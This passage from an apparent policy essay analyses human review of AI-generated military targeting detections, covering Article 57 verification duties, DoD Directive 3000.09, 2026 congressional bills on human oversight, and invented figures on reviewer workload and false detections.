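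No one has reported a backlog of detections in this case. Attention was scarce because the people and sensors that might have examined the vehicle were busy with the raid. The software worked as its developers intended and found a vehicle the observers had overlooked. It could not identify who was inside, and there is little time to find out when a vehicle is approaching a raid. Nobody has published how long the commander took or what other evidence was available. If Barakat's account is true, a correct detection still led to a wrongful strike, and a more accurate detector would not have prevented it.

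### Ukraine

A queue of fresh detections is more likely in the war in Ukraine, where two large armies are fighting and drones watch most of the front. Maven's reported error rate there implies 1,000 false detections in 100 square kilometres. At two minutes each, one reviewer would need more than 33 hours to reject them.

Public accounts of Maven's use do not include how many people did that work or how long they took. American officers passed "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, who then had to make their own decisions, so both armies may have contributed to any delay. The clearest evidence of delay concerns an earlier step, when Russian jamming caused some drone footage to take hours to reach reviewers.

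## What law and policy ask of the human check

The law of armed conflict sets no minimum time for checking a target. Its main rule on checking is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

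More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds every state and applies in civil wars too. The American and Israeli militaries accept that they must take feasible precautions, though they don't accept every detail of the protocol.

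The duty applies only to attacks, so an army that receives 900 detections an hour can leave most of them unopened without breaking the rule, as long as it doesn't strike them. The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon long disputed that this was customary law, but in 2023 it revised its law-of-war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

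### When an army makes its own queue

Britain and several other states define "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Lawyers can therefore disagree about whether an army has done what is feasible if it installs a detector, sets a low threshold, assigns 20 reviewers and then finds that they have only 80 seconds for each detection.

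In the army's defence, no treaty sets the number of analysts it must employ, and a poor army cannot be expected to match a rich one. Military considerations also count, because a launcher left unstruck may be used to kill people. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal accepted that commanders and aircrews need some discretion in choosing which resources to use to identify targets.

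The same committee said that a commander must set up an effective system to gather and evaluate information about targets. On this view, the commander who chose the threshold, the staffing and the pace was already planning attacks, so Article 57 applies to those choices as well as to the last 80 seconds.

A 2004 ruling by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission supports parts of both arguments. In 1998 Eritrean aircraft sent to bomb an airport at Mekele, in Ethiopia, hit a neighbourhood and a school. Eritrea said it had to use inexperienced crews because it had very few others. The commission accepted this, since the law does not require what is practically impossible. But it still held Eritrea liable, because two of the four bombing runs came nowhere near their targets and Eritrea did too little afterwards to prevent a repeat. By analogy, a real shortage of reviewers could excuse some limits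 on checking, but it would not excuse an army for using the reviewers it has carelessly or failing to fix a known fault. The analogy is loose, because the case was about aiming bombs rather than identifying targets.

The excuse for shorter checks is weakest when the army could have waited. In the invented example, the 20 reviewers can spend two minutes on each of 600 detections an hour and leave the other 298 alone. They need shorter checks only if the army wants to strike more targets. The excuse is much stronger for a launcher that is about to fire on a city, because waiting could also lead to civilian deaths.

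Responsibility may also be hard to assign to any one person. A reviewer allowed only 80 seconds may have done everything feasible, while the commander who set that pace did not. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff identified the wrong building as the target. The NATO review committee advised against holding the aircrew criminally responsible, because others had given them the target. It advised the same for senior leaders, because another agency had given them the wrong information. The outdated database entry behind the Minab strike could raise the same difficulty.

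### What Directive 3000.09 covers

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, adds a requirement that weapons with some autonomy be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The directive also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

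Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. Some semi-autonomous weapons find possible targets and show them to an operator, so the directive covers advice from the weapon itself.

The Maven Smart System is different because it only advises. A person gives the order, and a separate weapon carries it out. On the most natural reading, the directive's main requirements apply to the weapon, not the advisory software. The House Armed Services Committee seems to have read it that way, since its version of the annual defence bill would extend the directive to software for target development and engagement recommendations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan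 Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this a "big change".

The gap matters because advisory software largely determines how many detections reviewers receive. Senior officials may need to approve a new autonomous drone, but under this reading the directive would not require approval for a command to lower a detection threshold, even if doing so doubled its reviewers' workload.

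The policy has been unsettled throughout 2026. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's January AI memo apparently removed the requirement for human judgment. That claim is probably too strong, because on 5 June President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, which suggests that it was still in force. The outcome is unclear.

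The Pentagon can change the directive without asking Congress because it is an internal order, which is the main argument for putting its requirements into law. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that federal law does not clearly prohibit AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control.

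### Where Congress stands

The annual defence act is the most likely route for new rules. The full House had passed its version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a final 4,110-page text agreed between the two chambers. Neither chamber had yet passed it, and the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a bill to keep the government funded (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The AI rules described here come from the committee versions of the spring and summer, and negotiators may have changed or dropped them.

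The Senate committee's version would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop covered systems, and the systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses. The testing office would get more work, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

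The House committee's version covers advisory software more explicitly but leaves more of the content for the Pentagon to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* criticises the House version for failing to strengthen human control of autonomous weapons.

Record-keeping may be the most useful of these rules for the queue. If the records included when each detection arrived, when a reviewer opened it and when the reviewer decided, inspectors could calculate waits and review times. They could not do so from a record of only the software's data and logic.

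Senators also introduced separate bills, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require AI systems used to apply force to make errors no more often than trained people do. That would be better than having no standard, but software that examines ten times as many objects at the same error rate makes ten times as many errors for reviewers to catch.

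Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or unusual outputs for extra human review. This puts attention where it is most useful, but it takes staff time. If a tenth of the example's 898 detections an hour each got four more minutes of review, that would take six staff hours every hour, or 30 percent of the team's time.

### Letting machines search first

*Sensing the Threat* argues that too much manual work is the greater danger, and calls continued reliance on it a strategic vulnerability. Analysts answer personally for their judgments, and no doctrine explains how to treat a machine's confidence score or its errors, so agencies fall back on manual review. Agencies also tend to hold software to a higher standard than human analysts. Pierson wants software to do the first search by default, with manual scanning only where someone can justify it. People would still judge what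 the detected objects mean and what to do about them.

The best argument for machine search is that the alternative is often no search at all. Analysts, for example, got through only 15 percent of the video from Predator drones. Pierson also fears that China is putting automated monitoring into use faster. The public reporting cited for this describes wide use at sea and along borders, but it doesn't show that the monitoring leads to better decisions.

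"Manual review" can mean scanning raw images or checking what software has found. Pierson would largely end the scanning but still have people judge what the software finds. But when software searches more images, it produces more detections to judge, and Pierson gives no figures for how many reviewers that would take.

Machine search frees up analysts' time, but commanders can use that time for more targets instead of better checks. Pierson, who uses Israel as one model, says software there took over the first search so that people could concentrate on validation and context. The Israeli officers who described Lavender, however, said checks on junior targets took about 20 seconds each.

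The doctrine Pierson wants could help if it specified who sets the threshold and which detections may go unreviewed. Commanders would then choose openly what to leave unreviewed. Pierson also wants satellites to process images in orbit and send down only what matters. This would give analysts less to review, but nobody on the ground could check what a satellite had discarded unless it also sent down a random sample of the discarded material.

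Machine-first searching might also make analysts worse at noticing when the software is wrong, because they would rarely search images themselves. The Senate committee's version would have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes essential military skills. The possible loss of skill is more a reason for analysts to practice searching than for them to return to scanning everything.

### Approval and control

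Critics doubt that a person who approves a target necessarily controls the decision. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough as AI does more to identify targets and leaves less time to intervene. The witnesses were concerned about more than weapons that choose their own targets.

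The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing is better evidence of the critics' case than of how military commands operate. The commission is a bipartisan House body that examines human rights issues and does not vote on legislation.

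A 2003 accident with a Patriot air-defence battery supports the critics. After Patriots had shot down a British Tornado jet, the Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. An officer later took that step by ordering launchers to be ready. The order was meant as preparation, not a decision to shoot, but the system automatically fired on another friendly aircraft. According to an analysis cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the officer either didn't know that this would happen or forgot in the heat of the moment.

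With Maven, an operator could go from identifying a target to destroying it in four clicks, according to a New Yorker report relayed by Small Wars Journal (2026). The decision could still be careful if other staff had spent weeks studying the target beforehand. But if software found the target five minutes earlier, the clicks may be most of the human involvement.

Just Security asks whether operators who must validate hundreds of recommendations in a short time can exercise independent judgment. None of the Senate bills it compares fully defines meaningful human control or settles how much time and information reviewers need.

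William Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, supports congressional oversight but worries that rules could constrain useful AI and that Congress may be slow to loosen them as the software improves (Air & Space Forces Magazine). This is a fair objection to detailed rules about particular software, but a weaker one to requiring measurement of how well people catch mistakes, since better software would not make that measurement obsolete.

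An army could test human control the way the mammography researchers tested radiologists. It would add false nominations to the queue, count how many of them reviewers approved at different workloads, and stop them before any strike. If approvals of false nominations rose sharply when the queue was long, the human check would be failing when the army relied on it most.

### A second source

The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a House bill from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it became law. Missile defence would be exempt. Intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. The "or" could allow oversight alone, which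 might mean only watching a system that acts by itself.

There appears to be no public report of a vote on the bill. If it does not become law, alone or as part of another act, before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

The second source is the bill's strongest idea, because more time with the same picture cannot catch every mistake. At 80 seconds per detection, reviewers accept 700 real targets and 35 false detections an hour. If the second sensor from the earlier example checked these, 560 real targets and about four false detections would remain. This assumes that the sensor is no more likely to confirm a false detection that a reviewer accepted than any other false detection.

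Confirmation also requires sensor capacity. The bill reduces the load by covering only targets rather than every detection. In the example, 700 real detections an hour lead to 70 nominations. If each second look takes 15 minutes, about 18 must be under way at any moment. If the available sensors can manage only 40 looks an hour, the other 30 nominations have to wait, lapse or go ahead under an exception.

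The rule's effect depends on what counts as a non-AI source. A second analyst with the same picture might qualify, while a radio intercept translated by software might not. An old human-written file, like the one behind the Minab strike, could satisfy the rule and still be wrong. The rule would work better if it required a recent source that could fail in different ways from the first.

### A minimum time

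Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to gain even a basic understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps less after about seven. One of the two studies it cites was a laboratory test of how long drivers need to understand traffic around an automated car, so the figures may not apply to weapons.

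The same paper argues that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second minimum. The group describes five seconds as the shortest time in which judgment is possible, not a good one, and says operators also need training and well-designed displays. The group's strongest argument is that human involvement would become the default, and anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify the exception.

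The limit isn't designed to cover image review and would do almost nothing for it. At five seconds each, the example's 20 reviewers could process 14,400 detections an hour. Under the invented error curve, they would accept 89 percent of false detections. The 20-second check reported for Lavender would also easily satisfy the limit.

A longer minimum time for image review would reduce capacity, as Talbert's deliberate delays would. The table applies longer minimums to the example's 898 detections an hour. Its last two columns compare dropping the detections that nobody has time to review with passing them on unreviewed.

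| Time per detection and staff (invented figures) | Reviewed per hour | Real targets accepted by reviewers | False detections passed on if the rest are dropped | False detections passed on if the rest go forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds, 20 reviewers | 898 | 700 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 minutes, 20 reviewers | 600 | 467 | 13 | 79 |
| 3 minutes, 20 reviewers | 400 | 312 | 5 | 115 |
| 2 minutes, 33 reviewers | 898 | 700 | 19 | 19 |

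With 20 reviewers, the number of false detections passed on falls from 35 to five when each review must take at least three minutes and the army drops unreviewed detections. If the army passes them on instead, the number rises from 35 to 115. With more reviewers or fewer arrivals, the army would not have to choose between dropping unreviewed detections and passing them on.

Even then, a reviewer can wait out a minimum review time while looking at something else, and a supervisor with a long queue may come to treat the minimum as the expected time. A single minimum also doesn't require more time when a mistake could do more harm.

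A law would also have to specify what happens when the time runs out without an answer. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants human approval to be the normal requirement, which implies that silence should block the attack. If the weapon could fire after five seconds unless someone objected, an operator busy with another target would approve the attack by doing nothing.
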